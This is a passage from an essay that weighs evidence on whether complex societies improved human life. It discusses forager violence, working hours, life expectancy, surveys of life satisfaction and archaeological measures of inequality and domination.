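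The samples also contain different kinds of society. Fry and Söderberg left out settled foragers and village farmers, who have stores and land to fight over. Pinker's archaeological list includes Crow Creek, a farming village in South Dakota where attackers massacred nearly 500 people in the fourteenth century. The massacre is good evidence about violence in societies without a state, but not about violence among mobile foragers. Archaeologists are more likely to write about a massacre than about an ordinary cemetery, which raises the average rate of violent death, but they also miss many killings in which the weapon never touched bone, which lowers it.

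Rates of violent death vary enormously even among foragers with good records, and contact with states has affected some of these rates, so no average of these groups can safely stand for human life before states. In Gurven and Kaplan's data, violence caused 3.2 per cent of deaths among the Hadza and 55.5 per cent among the Ache while they lived in the forest. The Ache figure includes infanticide and clashes with rural Paraguayans, so settlers from a growing state did some of the killing that others have counted as evidence of life without a state. The anthropologist Hawks, in *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers*, discusses evidence that rates of violent death were more than ten times higher among the Hiwi and Ache than among the Hadza and !Kung in Africa, perhaps because colonial governments had already reduced fighting there.

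The share of deaths caused by violence also depends on how many people die of other causes, so a high share does not always mean short lives. Violence caused such a large share of Ache deaths partly because few Ache died of illness. The forest Ache had the highest life expectancy of the five forager groups, slightly above that of the much more peaceful Hadza.

Outside authority seems to have made the Ache safer. Gurven and Kaplan attribute the lower death rates after settlement largely to fewer killings and forest accidents, which they link to missionaries and the state. This supports part of Keeley's and Pinker's case, since a government that punishes killers can interrupt a feud. But the Ache are a small group under a modern state, and early states also conquered their neighbours, enslaved captives and put down revolts. No death records are good enough to show whether a peasant in one of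 the first kingdoms was safer than a forager beyond its borders.

### Work and leisure

The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers "the original affluent society", first at a conference in 1966 and then in *Stone Age Economics* (1972). He reasoned that people are affluent when they can easily satisfy their wants, which they can do by producing a lot or by wanting little. Foragers have to carry whatever they own, so more possessions would burden them. Sahlins relied on Lee's study of a !Kung camp, where adults spent about 15 hours a week getting food, and on observations in Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where people spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing it.

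Critics objected to both the evidence and the definition. The Australian observations covered small groups for two weeks at most. Lee's 15 hours left out making tools, fetching water, cooking and other work in camp. When he later added tool-making and housework, the total came to a little over 40 hours a week, still without childcare. Comparing 15 hours with an office worker's 40 is therefore misleading, since the office worker also shops, cooks and cleans after work. *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (Kaplan, 2000) added that the !Kung were often hungry and lost many of their children. Wanting little may also be an adaptive preference, one shaped by the lack of alternatives. For example, a mother who has never heard of antibiotics does not want them, even though they would help her child.

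Sahlins's claim is stronger as a comparison between foragers and early farmers. It is hard to test by comparing a desert people with a distant rice-growing village, because their climates and customs differ as well as their work. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019), in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, avoided much of this problem by studying one people, the Agta, some of whom only forage while others also grow rice. Over two years, they recorded what 359 people in ten communities were doing at regular intervals between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m.

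*Farmers have less leisure time than hunter-gatherers, study suggests* (University of Cambridge, 2019) reports that people in camps that did more farming and other non-foraging work spent more time working away from camp and had less leisure, a difference of about ten hours a week. The difference came mostly from women, who did far more work outside the camp in the farming communities. The study compared different camps and did not follow the same people as they took up farming, so the camps that farm may have been short of game or land to begin with. ZME Science reports that Abigail Page, a co-author, also warned against drawing direct conclusions about prehistory from living foragers, but noted that if the first farmers did work harder, it is puzzling that anyone took up farming.

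Part of the answer is that farming supports more people on the same land. Farming populations could grow if families had more surviving children, even if each person worked longer and ate worse. Once a valley held more people than wild food could feed, they could not easily return to foraging.

The working week grew longer during early industrialisation and shortened later. Michael Huberman and Chris Minns (2007) found that full-time workers in industrial countries typically worked around 60 hours a week or more in 1870 and around 40 by 2000. People in these countries now also spend much of their youth in school and many years in retirement, which weekly figures leave out. Over a lifetime, they may well have more free time than early farmers had. The comparison with foragers is much less certain and depends heavily on whether cooking, childcare and commuting count as work.

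### Complexity, knowledge or wealth?

The best evidence that complexity alone does not lengthen lives is that states had officials, writing and specialised trades for some 5,000 years before child deaths fell. Throughout that time, about half of children died before adulthood. There is little sign that farming and states made the average life longer, healthier or more leisurely, though they supported much larger populations and some states may have reduced killing within their borders.

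Industrialisation did not immediately lengthen lives either. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy at birth in Manchester and Liverpool was below 30 in the 1840s, when the average for England and Wales was about 41. These cities were among the most industrial places on earth, with great wealth and an elaborate division of labour, yet their inhabitants died about as young as foragers. Large gains in life expectancy came later, with clean water, sewers, better food, vaccination and eventually antibiotics.

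Wealth helped to pay for these things, but countries did not have to become rich to benefit from them. The demographer Samuel Preston (1975) found that life expectancy was considerably higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s among countries with the same national income. He estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the worldwide gain over this period, and that most of the rest came from factors such as new medical knowledge and public health programmes. The same pattern is visible today. Life expectancy in Africa is projected to be 64.4 years in 2026 (United Nations projections, listed in INED's *All countries*), 30 years more than in Sweden in the 1750s.

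Knowledge therefore contributed more to the gain in survival than local wealth or local complexity did. But medical knowledge and the vaccines that come from it depend on complex societies. A poor country with few specialists can import them only because specialists in other countries produce them. Complexity seems to have been necessary for the gain in survival, but not sufficient.

Comparisons between modern countries cannot settle how much additional complexity would help. *Economic Complexity Alignment and Sustainable Development* (De Wettinck, De Bruyne and colleagues, 2025) cites research that associates economic complexity with better national health. But economic complexity is measured by the sophistication of a country's exports, which is only one aspect of social complexity, and countries that export sophisticated goods also tend to be rich, well schooled and well governed.

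Many of the remaining child deaths result more from poor organisation and a lack of money than from missing knowledge. Deaths before the age of five fell by 3.9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2015, but by only 1.5 per cent a year from 2015 to 2024. Sharrow and colleagues write that effective treatments already exist, and they blame the slowdown on too little money, uneven delivery and weak political commitment. Pneumonia, malaria and diarrhoea are still leading causes of death among children who survive their first month. The additions to society that would help these children most are fairly ordinary, such as a clinic with a trained nurse and a reliable supply of drugs.

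## Are people in complex societies more satisfied with their lives?

Reliable medical care can keep children alive, but it doesn't guarantee that they will grow up content. The usual measure of contentment is life satisfaction, a person's own rating of their life as a whole, typically from 0 to 10. Pollsters now collect these ratings in most countries. The large polls compare them with national income, which tends to rise with complexity but isn't the same thing. Surveys of foragers, herders and small farmers address the question more directly, but they are much smaller.

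### Two questions, two answers

Pollsters mostly measure life satisfaction with one of two questions. In the Cantril ladder, people imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best) and say which step they stand on. The Gallup World Poll includes this question every year in more than 140 countries, and the *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by the answers. The other question is how satisfied people are with their life as a whole.

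The ladder seems to make people think about rank. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,581 British adults different versions of the question and asked what the top of the scale meant to them. With the original wording, 17.3 per cent of the words people used were about power or money. That share fell by more than a third when the researchers removed the ladder, and by more than half when they also removed the words "bottom" and "top". Fewer than a third of the people who saw the original ladder wanted to be on its highest step, even though that step represented the best possible life for them.

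*Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) compared the satisfaction question with the ladder among about 200,000 people in 22 countries. In every country, satisfaction answers were, on average, more closely related than ladder answers to people's ratings of their happiness, health, relationships, sense of purpose and other aspects of their lives. The satisfaction question comes from the same set of items as those ratings, which may have strengthened the correlations a little. The choice of question also changes which countries look successful. Sweden does less well on satisfaction than on the ladder, while Indonesia and the Philippines have high satisfaction scores.

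### Rich countries and growing ones

On the ladder, rich countries score much higher than poor ones. In the 2022 *World Happiness Report*, no country with an income below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. Finland came first in 2026 with 7.764, but Costa Rica, much poorer than the Nordic countries, came fourth, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Finland Is Named the Happiest Country in the World* (2026). The pattern is weaker for the satisfaction question. In the latest round of the World Values Survey, which uses that question, national averages had no significant relationship with income.

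The economist Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that comparing countries at one time can give a different answer from following them over many years. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) sets out the modern version of his finding. At any given time, richer people and richer countries report higher satisfaction, but over the long run, satisfaction does not rise faster in countries whose economies grow faster. Satisfaction did rise in most of the countries that Easterlin and O'Connor studied, but for reasons that seem to have little to do with growth. In India it stagnated while the economy grew rapidly.

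Much of the dispute is about how to test this. Satisfaction falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so a few years of data can show satisfaction rising with income even if booms and slumps have no lasting effect. Easterlin therefore wanted at least ten years of data, and preferably a full business cycle. He and O'Connor also grouped 13 formerly communist countries separately, because their records begin after the collapse of communism and mostly show a recovery.

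O'Connor reports that even on the largest estimate, a country growing one percentage point faster every year would need about a century to raise average satisfaction by one point. By then it would be about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. In Gallup's comparison between countries, people in a country 2.7 times as rich as another are only about half a point more satisfied on average. The largest estimate for growth over time is therefore no smaller than the difference between rich and poor countries that it is supposed to contradict. Other estimates are smaller, and many are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the data may be too noisy to tell a modest benefit from none.

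Easterlin's best-known critics, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, argue that satisfaction does rise with economic development. Wolfers wrote in Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, Again* that Easterlin had tried to refute their findings and failed. A newer criticism is that people change how they use the rating scale. Suppose a woman rates her life 6 in both 1960 and 1970, but in 1970 she remembers her earlier life as a 4. Her life may have improved while her standards rose. Prati and Senik used remembered ratings to correct for such shifts in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2026), and found that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

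The correction relies on memory, and people may remember the past as worse than it was because they like to think they have made progress. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, an online essay, suggests a check that doesn't. Unhappy people are more likely to make big changes in their lives, so if the scale has stretched, a low score should predict such changes less well than it used to. The essay concludes that there is some evidence against a rise in happiness. Researchers still disagree about whether the scale has kept its meaning, so for now the flat American trend is weak evidence that growth didn't improve people's lives.

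If growth does not raise satisfaction, something else must explain why people in rich countries report more of it. Easterlin argued that the countries that industrialised first were also the first to adopt policies for stable employment, worker protection and a social safety net. He concluded that full employment and safety nets make people happier. Unemployment insurance needs contribution records, claims offices and rules about who qualifies, so on this account some kinds of complexity raise satisfaction even if higher incomes do not.

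### Villages with high scores

Large polls rarely provide much information about people who live mainly from local resources. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, put the satisfaction question to 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents. They farmed, fished, herded or foraged, and only 64 per cent of their households received any cash during the study. Their average score was 6.8. The researchers had chosen the sites for a project on climate change, not because the people there seemed happy.

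Scores varied widely between sites, as this selection shows:

| Site and group | Average satisfaction (0–10) | Value of shop-bought goods per person |
|---|---|---|
| Western highlands, Guatemala (farmers) | 8.6 | $560 |
| Juruá River, Brazil (river communities) | 8.4 | $232 |
| Shangri-la, China (Tibetans) | 7.9 | $3,149 |
| Ba, Fiji (iTaukei) | 7.4 | $183 |
| Bolivian Amazon (Tsimane') | 6.3 | $141 |
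| Ordos Desert, China (Mongolians) | 5.3 | $4,376 |
| Chiredzi, Zimbabwe (farmers) | 5.1 | $4 |

Better-off sites tended to report higher satisfaction, despite exceptions such as the Ordos Desert. The team compared the relationship with Gallup's by fitting a straight line to each set of averages, using the logarithm of income:

- **Small-scale sites:** satisfaction = 4.7 + 0.9 × log₁₀(income)
- **Gallup countries:** ladder score = 0.2 + 1.2 × log₁₀(income)

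A tenfold rise in income went with 0.9 points more life satisfaction at the small-scale sites and 1.2 points more in the Gallup countries. The uncertainty ranges for these slopes overlap. But at an income of $1,000, the fitted lines predict a score of about 7.4 for a small-scale site and 3.8 for a country, a gap of 3.6 points.

Galbraith and colleagues warn against taking this gap at face value, because the two lines come from different questions. In the same countries, satisfaction scores in the latest World Values Survey average 1.0 point higher than Gallup's ladder scores, and earlier comparisons found a larger difference where incomes were low.

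The income figures are also doubtful. The researchers estimated income from the value of goods such as motorbikes, phones and machetes, and left out livestock and home-made tools. This method gives a farmer in Chiredzi an income of about $4 a year, which nobody could live on unless they got most of their food and shelter in other ways. An earlier study of 33 similar communities put cash income at $593 per adult, but total income at $2,174 once it counted crops, animals and forest products. If the villagers' total incomes were also nearly four times their cash incomes, Gallup's line would predict a score about 0.7 points higher. The wording and the uncounted income together might therefore explain about half of the gap, though the rest is still large enough to be interesting.

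Regional culture may explain some of the high scores. All five sites that averaged 8.0 or more are in Latin America, and Costa Rica's place in the Gallup ranking suggests that Latin Americans in complex societies also report more satisfaction than their incomes would predict. The six sites in sub-Saharan Africa averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, so living in a small community does not seem to be enough to make people satisfied.

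People's village mattered much more than their wealth. Household wealth alone explained about 5 per cent of the variation in satisfaction between individuals, while wealth and village together explained 35 per cent. The villages may differ in trust, health, safety or closeness to nature. They also differ in language, and a different researcher ran the survey at each site, so some of the variation may come from how people understood the question. At the four sites where interviewers gave examples of a good or bad life, the average satisfaction score was 5.8, compared with 7.1 elsewhere. This difference was not statistically significant, but with so few sites only a very large effect would have been.

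### Foragers and forest villages

Other surveys give less striking results. *Happy just because* (Reyes-García, Gallois and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 474 adults among the Tsimane', the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Indonesian Borneo, each interviewed up to four times over a year. The most common answer in all three groups was that life was "good", and average scores were slightly above the middle of the scale. *Subjective well-being across the life course among non-industrialized populations* (Gurven, Buoro and colleagues, 2024) gives averages from nearly the same sample. Converted to a 0–10 scale, they are about 5.5 for the Punan, 6.0 for the Tsimane' and 7.0 for the Baka. The Tsimane' figure is close to the 6.3 in the 19-site survey, which is some evidence that the answers are meaningful.

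Gurven and colleagues also analysed answers from 6,970 adults who lived near forests in 23 low-income countries. Only 48.9 per cent called their lives good, and 29 per cent said they were not good. Satisfaction was lower among people who had recently been ill, lost a relative or lost a harvest. It was higher among those who trusted their neighbours, had someone to turn to for help, were wealthier or had more education.

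That study was mainly about how well-being changes with age. Many surveys in rich countries find that it dips in middle age and then recovers. The team found little sign of a recovery in subsistence communities, and among the Tsimane', symptoms of depression increased over most of adulthood. They suggest that pensions and affordable health care may make old age easier in rich countries, whereas a farmer or hunter with a bad back loses food and status. Researchers still disagree about how common the recovery is, even in rich countries. But if the team's explanation is right, elderly people gain more from complex institutions than a society's average score shows.

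The Hadza are a better test, because many of them still live by foraging. In *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2020) asked 145 Hadza and 156 Poles four questions about happiness, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The Hadza averaged 5.83, about 1.3 points more than the Poles. Among Poles over 40, older people were less happy, but the Hadza showed no such decline.

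The two groups did not interpret all four questions in the same way, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers recruited some participants through others, which can leave out isolated and unhappy people. Poland may also not be typical of complex societies. In earlier studies that used the same questions, samples from the United States and Mexico averaged 5.62 and 5.68, only slightly below the Hadza. These results suggest that foragers can be as happy as people in rich countries, but one small group is not enough to show that they usually are.

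### Comparison and adaptation

People in a complex society could have far more than foragers and still be no more satisfied, if the standards by which they judge their lives rise along with their possessions. This can happen through social comparison, in which people judge their lives against other people's. A man who gets a pay rise feels better off than his neighbours, but if they all get the same rise, nobody has moved ahead of the others. This would explain why richer people are more satisfied than poorer people in the same country, while growth that benefits everyone adds little to satisfaction.

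Allmis, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile but Miserable*, use comparison to explain a puzzle about social mobility, meaning how far people's incomes depend on their own ability and not on their parents' position. In the third of American counties with the least mobility, more mobility went with greater well-being (a correlation of 0.27). In the third with the most, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). The researchers' model gives each person *i* a level of well-being, *U*:

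Uᵢ = u(xᵢ, yᵢ) − Σⱼ GᵢⱼF(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The first term is the satisfaction a person gets from their own consumption, *x*, given their earning potential, *y*. The second adds up the pain of comparison with each friend *j* who consumes more. *G* is the weight the person gives to that friend, and *F* is a penalty that grows faster as the gap in consumption widens.

A simplified example shows why mobility can eventually hurt. Suppose the able child of rich parents always has 10 and the less able child of poor parents always has 0. The other two, an able child of poor parents and a less able child of rich parents, have a total of 10 between them. People compare themselves only with those who have the same ability or the same background, and the pain of each comparison is the square of the gap.

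With little mobility, the able poor child has 1 and the less able rich child has 9. The four painful gaps are 9, 9, 1 and 1, so the total pain is 81 + 81 + 1 + 1 = 164. With more mobility, both children have 5, so every gap is 5 and the total pain falls to 100. If the able poor child then rises to 9 and the less able rich child falls to 1, the total returns to 164, but the large gaps are now between people who grew up in similar homes.

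The evidence for the downward part of the curve is weak. The researchers inferred well-being from the mood of 2.6 billion tweets, and people who tweet are not typical of their county. Well-being peaks where children from poor families reach, on average, about the 46th to the 52nd percentile of the national income distribution, depending on what else the analysis takes into account. The typical county is at about the 43rd, so most counties would still benefit from more mobility. Some of the most mobile counties had also just been through an oil boom, which raised rents for people who did not share in it.

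Still, the model suggests that complexity can make people less satisfied with their lives. In a society with many occupations and large differences in pay, people have more chances to fall behind their old classmates. Where custom obliges a hunter to share his meat, the gaps between friends are smaller. However, the study covers only American counties, so it does not show that foragers suffer less from comparison.

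The other reason standards rise is adaptation, since people get used to what they have. A first refrigerator is a delight, but after a year its owner barely notices it. According to O'Connor, Easterlin thought that people adapt less to changes in health and family life than to changes in income. If so, the gains from keeping children alive should last longer than the gains from new possessions. Adaptation can also make people content with hardship, so a high satisfaction score in a poor village may partly reflect an adaptive preference.

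### Close ties and evolved needs

Small communities may also provide things people never tire of, such as company and help from those they know well. The forest villagers who could rely on others were more satisfied, and when the Tsimane', Baka and Punan explained their ratings, they often mentioned family, visitors or quarrels. But they mentioned health even more often, and they gave reasons mostly when they were dissatisfied. Reyes-García and colleagues conclude that the greatest gains might come from removing what makes people unhappy. For many of these people, that would mean treating illness, one of the things complex societies do best.

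The mismatch hypothesis holds that human emotions evolved in small groups, so life among strangers, bosses and large inequalities may cause distress that our ancestors seldom felt. Basilico (2026), in *Gatherer ancestry associated with national happiness*, traces the idea to Rousseau and cites a study of Hadza men that found no link between status and stress, although studies in rich countries regularly find one. The hypothesis is plausible for particular problems, such as loneliness. It is incomplete as a general account of happiness, because natural selection favours traits that help people survive and reproduce, and worry and envy may have helped them do so in small groups too.

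Basilico looked for traces of this in modern countries. He started with an atlas of 1,265 traditional societies that records how each got most of its food. He then used the languages people speak today to estimate what share of each country's population descends from societies that lived mainly by gathering. People were happier on average in countries where this share was larger, even after he allowed for income and several historical differences. The result for ancestry from hunting societies was weaker, and it disappeared when he compared countries only within the same continent.

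The share of gatherer ancestry averages only 0.048 per cent across 102 countries and never exceeds 1.26 per cent. Basilico measures happiness from 0 to 1. In his main estimate, average happiness rises by 13.58 times the gatherer share, or about 0.17 for the country with the highest share.

The descendants of gatherers could not produce such a rise through their own happiness alone. Average happiness is about 0.7, so even if all of them were perfectly happy, they would be only 0.3 above average. In a country where they make up 1.26 per cent of the population, they would raise the average by less than 0.004. The estimated effect is about 45 times as large.

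Either the gatherers' culture must have spread to everybody else, or the countries where their languages survive must be happier for other reasons. Basilico mentions both possibilities and warns against reading the result as cause and effect. He also gives the standard deviation of gatherer ancestry as 0.18 per cent in one place and 0.4 per cent in another. If the smaller figure is correct, a typical difference in ancestry is associated with less than half the difference in happiness that he reports. The study is a reason to look further, but it provides very little evidence about whether foraging made people happy.

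### What the surveys can compare

These communities all deal with neighbours, markets and governments that are part of complex societies. Most Tsimane' live in permanent villages with schools, and many sell rice or palm thatch. The Baka have largely settled along logging roads, and some Punan earn wages on government projects. Some of the medicines that keep children alive in these communities also come from complex societies. Their scores therefore show that people can be satisfied with very little money while living at the edge of a complex society, but not how satisfied people would be if no complex society existed.

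Being at the edge may also lower these peoples' scores, because many have lost land or faced discrimination, which has nothing to do with the simplicity of their lives. Comparing members of the same people avoids some of these difficulties. Frackowiak and colleagues cite a study of the Himba, herders in Namibia, which found that rural Himba were more satisfied than those who had moved to town, and that both groups were more satisfied than a British sample. But people who move to town may have been dissatisfied before they left, and a newcomer's life in a poor district is only one version of life in a complex society.

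Surveys also leave out everyone who has died. Suppose adults in two villages all rate their lives 7, but half of the children die in one village and hardly any in the other. Grief might lower the first village's score for a while, but the lost years never enter the average. The two villages could have the same average satisfaction even though a child born in the second could expect to live about twice as long.

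## Does complexity have to bring inequality and domination?

Average welfare in a society can be high even if a few people own most of the land and give all the orders. Many critics of complexity think it usually concentrates wealth and power in this way. They object to the inequality and to domination, which means being subject to another person's power to interfere at will, whether or not that person uses it. A tenant with a kind landlord may live as well as a farmer who owns his land, but the landlord can still evict him.

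### Surplus and numbers

According to the traditional account, inequality began with farming. Farmers could grow more food than they ate and store grain for years. Some families gained control of the stores, fields and herds and left them to their children. Rulers then arose to protect this property or to take a share of it. Friedrich Engels gave a version of this account in the nineteenth century, and the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe gave another in the twentieth.

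Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025) point out in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* that a surplus does not have to end up in a few hands. Neighbours can divide it equally. They can also use a better crop or tool to work less instead of producing a surplus, as Anna the potter could. Inequality may not even have required farming. Dow and Reed (2023) propose in *The economics of early inequality* that inequality first arose between places, when foragers settled at rich sites and kept outsiders away, sometimes by force.

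Another argument is that large groups need hierarchy to decide anything. In a group of n people, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might disagree. A band of 20 has 190 such pairs, and a town of 10,000 has about 50 million. The archaeologist Gregory Johnson (1982) called the resulting difficulty "scalar stress". If a town has to repair a canal before the next flood, its people cannot all discuss the repair with one another, but a chief can decide quickly.

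But Johnson also described groups that decide in stages, first within families and then between them. Suppose 7,776 people meet in groups of six, and each group sends one delegate to a new group of six, which does the same. After four rounds, a final council of six can speak for everyone, and nobody has dealt with more than five others at once. This system has several levels but no ruler, as long as each group can replace its delegate. The sociologist Robert Michels (1911) doubted that members could keep such control for long. Even in the socialist parties of his day, which believed in equality, full-time leaders took charge because they knew the party's business better than the members did and controlled its funds and newspapers. So large groups do need levels of decision, but we need historical evidence to show how often the people at the top turned their position into lasting power.

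### What a house can show

Most early societies left no tax records, but archaeologists can measure the floors of their houses. The Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) project has collected the sizes of more than 47,000 houses from over 1,100 settlements, covering more than 10,000 years. For each settlement with at least five houses from about the same time, the researchers calculate a Gini coefficient. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when all houses are the same size, to 1, when one house has all the space.

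The Gini coefficient is the average difference in size between two houses, divided by twice the average size. Suppose a village has four houses of 30 square metres and one of 80. The average difference is 20 and the average size is 40, so the coefficient is 20/80, or 0.25. If the largest house were 180 square metres instead, the coefficient would be 0.5.

Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, conclude that in preindustrial societies, house size reflects a household's income better than its accumulated wealth. One piece of evidence is that storage takes up a smaller share of larger houses. This suggests that rich families exchanged their extra grain for valuables, coins or favours owed to them, which take up little room.

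House sizes probably understate inequality of wealth. They don't distinguish owners from tenants, so a landlord's six houses are counted as if six families owned them. They also miss other kinds of wealth. McCoy, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*, give the example of Great Zimbabwe, where there is strong evidence of differences in wealth but the Gini coefficient for houses is only 0.256.

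Slavery is a more serious omission. *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out because the project could not record it consistently, and the housing of enslaved people is hard to find. Each coefficient also covers only one settlement, so it misses the gap between a capital and the villages that feed it. Above all, house sizes measure inequality and not domination, so a labour camp with identical huts would score 0.

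### After the first farmers

Kerig and colleagues compared settlements from the 2,000 years before and after farming became common in each of nine regions. Typical Gini coefficients mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.3. They found no clear change after crops, herding or animal-drawn ploughs became common. Some regions, such as the Andes, have too few settlements to rule out a change, but in western Asia and Cyprus the estimated effect is fairly precise and close to zero.

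Inequality generally rose later, as these averages from Kohler and colleagues show:

| Years since farming became common locally | Settlements | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0–1,500 | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500–3,000 | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000–4,500 | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 |

The rows cover different places as well as different times. About a third of the settlements in the third row are in central Mexico, and nearly two-thirds of those in the fourth are in Britain. Within the sample, though, nearly all of the increase came in settlements that belonged to a ranked network of villages and towns, especially those near the top. Small settlements outside such networks stayed at about 0.25 or slightly below, even long after their people took up farming. Some foragers were already less equal than that, and fishing villages on the north-west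 coast of North America reached 0.38.

A shortage of land seems to have contributed more to inequality than farming itself. Where land is plentiful, a would-be landlord has trouble keeping workers, because they can clear their own fields. Where good land is scarce, its owners have an advantage they can pass on to their children. A team of oxen can have a similar effect, since it lets one household farm much more land than its neighbours. *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality* (Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports an average Gini coefficient of 0.394 where land or similar property limited production, and 0.239 where labour did.

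The Carpathian Basin, the plain around modern Hungary, is an exception to the general rise in inequality. In *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues (2025) traced inequality there from the first farmers, around 6000 BC, to the Late Bronze Age. The average Gini coefficient for houses was 0.210 in the earlier part of this period and 0.202 in the later part. Only 11 of their 68 coefficients come from the Bronze Age, and there is a long gap in the evidence after 3800 BC, so they could have missed a temporary rise. Grave goods were much more unequal, with an average coefficient of about 0.73, which also hardly changed over time.

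Duffy and colleagues suggest that people kept inequality down by burying valuables with the dead, digging enormous ditches together, and moving away. Settlements lasted about 400 years on average in the earlier period and about 200 in the later one. The drop could mean that families left when somebody became too powerful, but people may also have moved more often because they had come to depend on herding. The basin is good evidence that farming, ploughs and bronze do not inevitably make people unequal, but it shows little about cities, because the Bronze Age communities that left the richest graves had only a few hundred people each.

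### Cities, walls and governments

Southwest Asia is a better place to study cities, because some of the earliest arose there. *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia* (Chelazzi and Lawrence, 2026) analysed 1,852 buildings at 80 sites, dating from about 13,100 to 580 BC. Settlement size had almost no correlation with inequality in family-level and local societies (−0.02) or in chiefdoms and similar societies (0.09). In states and empires, larger settlements tended to be more unequal (0.57).

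Even in states and empires, this was true only of major centres, such as capitals. Their average Gini coefficient was 0.526, and Babylon's was 0.839. Lesser settlements averaged 0.303, and the larger ones among them were no more unequal than the rest. Settlements whose houses were large for the settlement's size were not more unequal either, so prosperity alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

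Chelazzi and Lawrence conclude that political institutions determined who gained from city life. But settlements in the simpler societies were mostly small, so a link between size and inequality would have been harder to detect there, and only 21 cases came from major centres.

War may have helped to create such institutions. McCoy and colleagues used fortifications as a sign of war or the threat of it. In Southwest Asia, fortified settlements were no more unequal than others for about 4,000 years after farming began. They became more unequal than others around the time that less collective governments, in which fewer people shared power, appeared. Under such governments, the Gini coefficient averaged 0.406 at fortified settlements and 0.299 at unfortified ones. The equivalent figures for south-eastern North America were 0.270 and 0.200.

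The earliest fortified settlements in Southwest Asia had a single wall around everybody. Some later ones also had inner walls, and these were especially unequal, with Gini coefficients above 0.55. McCoy and colleagues believe the inner walls protected the richest families from their neighbours as well as from invaders. However, walls can also hold back floods or display power. Inequality may also sometimes have come before the fortifications, since a rich town has more to defend.

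*Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (Feinman, Quequezana and Green, 2025) is the most direct test of whether government matters. The number of levels in a polity's hierarchy accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in inequality across all settlements, and 27 per cent across those with at least 50 measured houses. Adding a score for autocracy raised the second figure to 42 per cent. Of 29 capitals and other leading centres of collectively governed polities with at least three levels, only two, Xochicalco and Tenochtitlan in Mexico, were more unequal than the trend among autocratic centres with the same number of levels would predict.

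These results may exaggerate the effect of government, because the experts judged autocracy partly from architecture. A palace could raise both a city's autocracy score and its Gini coefficient. Kohler and colleagues used the same database but allowed for more factors. They found a clear link between centralised government and inequality in Europe, but not in the world as a whole. In the Americas, they found weak evidence of the opposite relationship. Government probably matters, but its effect seems to depend on the region and other conditions there.

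*Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* (Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) found that more unequal settlements tended to last longer, which defenders of hierarchy could take as evidence that inequality makes societies more stable. But the link was weak, and it fell just short of statistical significance after allowing for size, rank and the time since farming began. The paper concluded that inequality did not itself make settlements last. Large centres could draw food from the surrounding villages in bad years, which would help them survive and make some of their inhabitants rich. Teotihuacan in Mexico, Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley and Athens were large and long-lived but had low Gini coefficients.

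### Grain and coercion

In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that the earliest states depended on taxing grain. People in Mesopotamia had farmed and lived in villages for some 4,000 years before states appeared, so farming and settled life were not enough to produce them. Wheat and barley ripen above ground at a predictable time and keep well once dry, so a tax collector can see the harvest, measure it and carry it away. Cassava can stay in the soil for a year or more, and officials have to dig it up to take it.

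Rulers also needed people to grow the grain. Scott argued that many subjects fled disease, taxes and forced labour, so early states replaced them with war captives and built walls partly to keep taxpayers in. When such a state fell, its peasants may have been better off. Luke Kemp also stresses this possibility in *Goliath's Curse* (2025).

The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) support the claim about grain. Across a large sample of societies, they found that growing cereals predicted political hierarchy, but land productivity did not. Still, cereals were not essential. Hawaiian kings ruled people who grew mainly taro and sweet potatoes, and the Inca state stored freeze-dried potatoes as well as maize. Scott's evidence on coercion comes largely from Mesopotamia, where specialists disagree about how much of the work slaves and captives did. Walls also kept enemies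 out, and it is hard to tell from ruins which purpose mattered more.

Feinman and colleagues give almost the opposite account of taxation. They argue that rulers who depend on the labour of many ordinary people have to offer them something in return, such as public works, while rulers who control metals, herds or trade routes can grow rich without their cooperation. The rulers Scott describes also depended on their subjects, but they used force. Which approach works better for rulers may depend on how easily people can leave or resist. A farmer in the Carpathian Basin could start again elsewhere more easily than a peasant in a river valley surrounded by desert.

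### Large settlements without evident rulers

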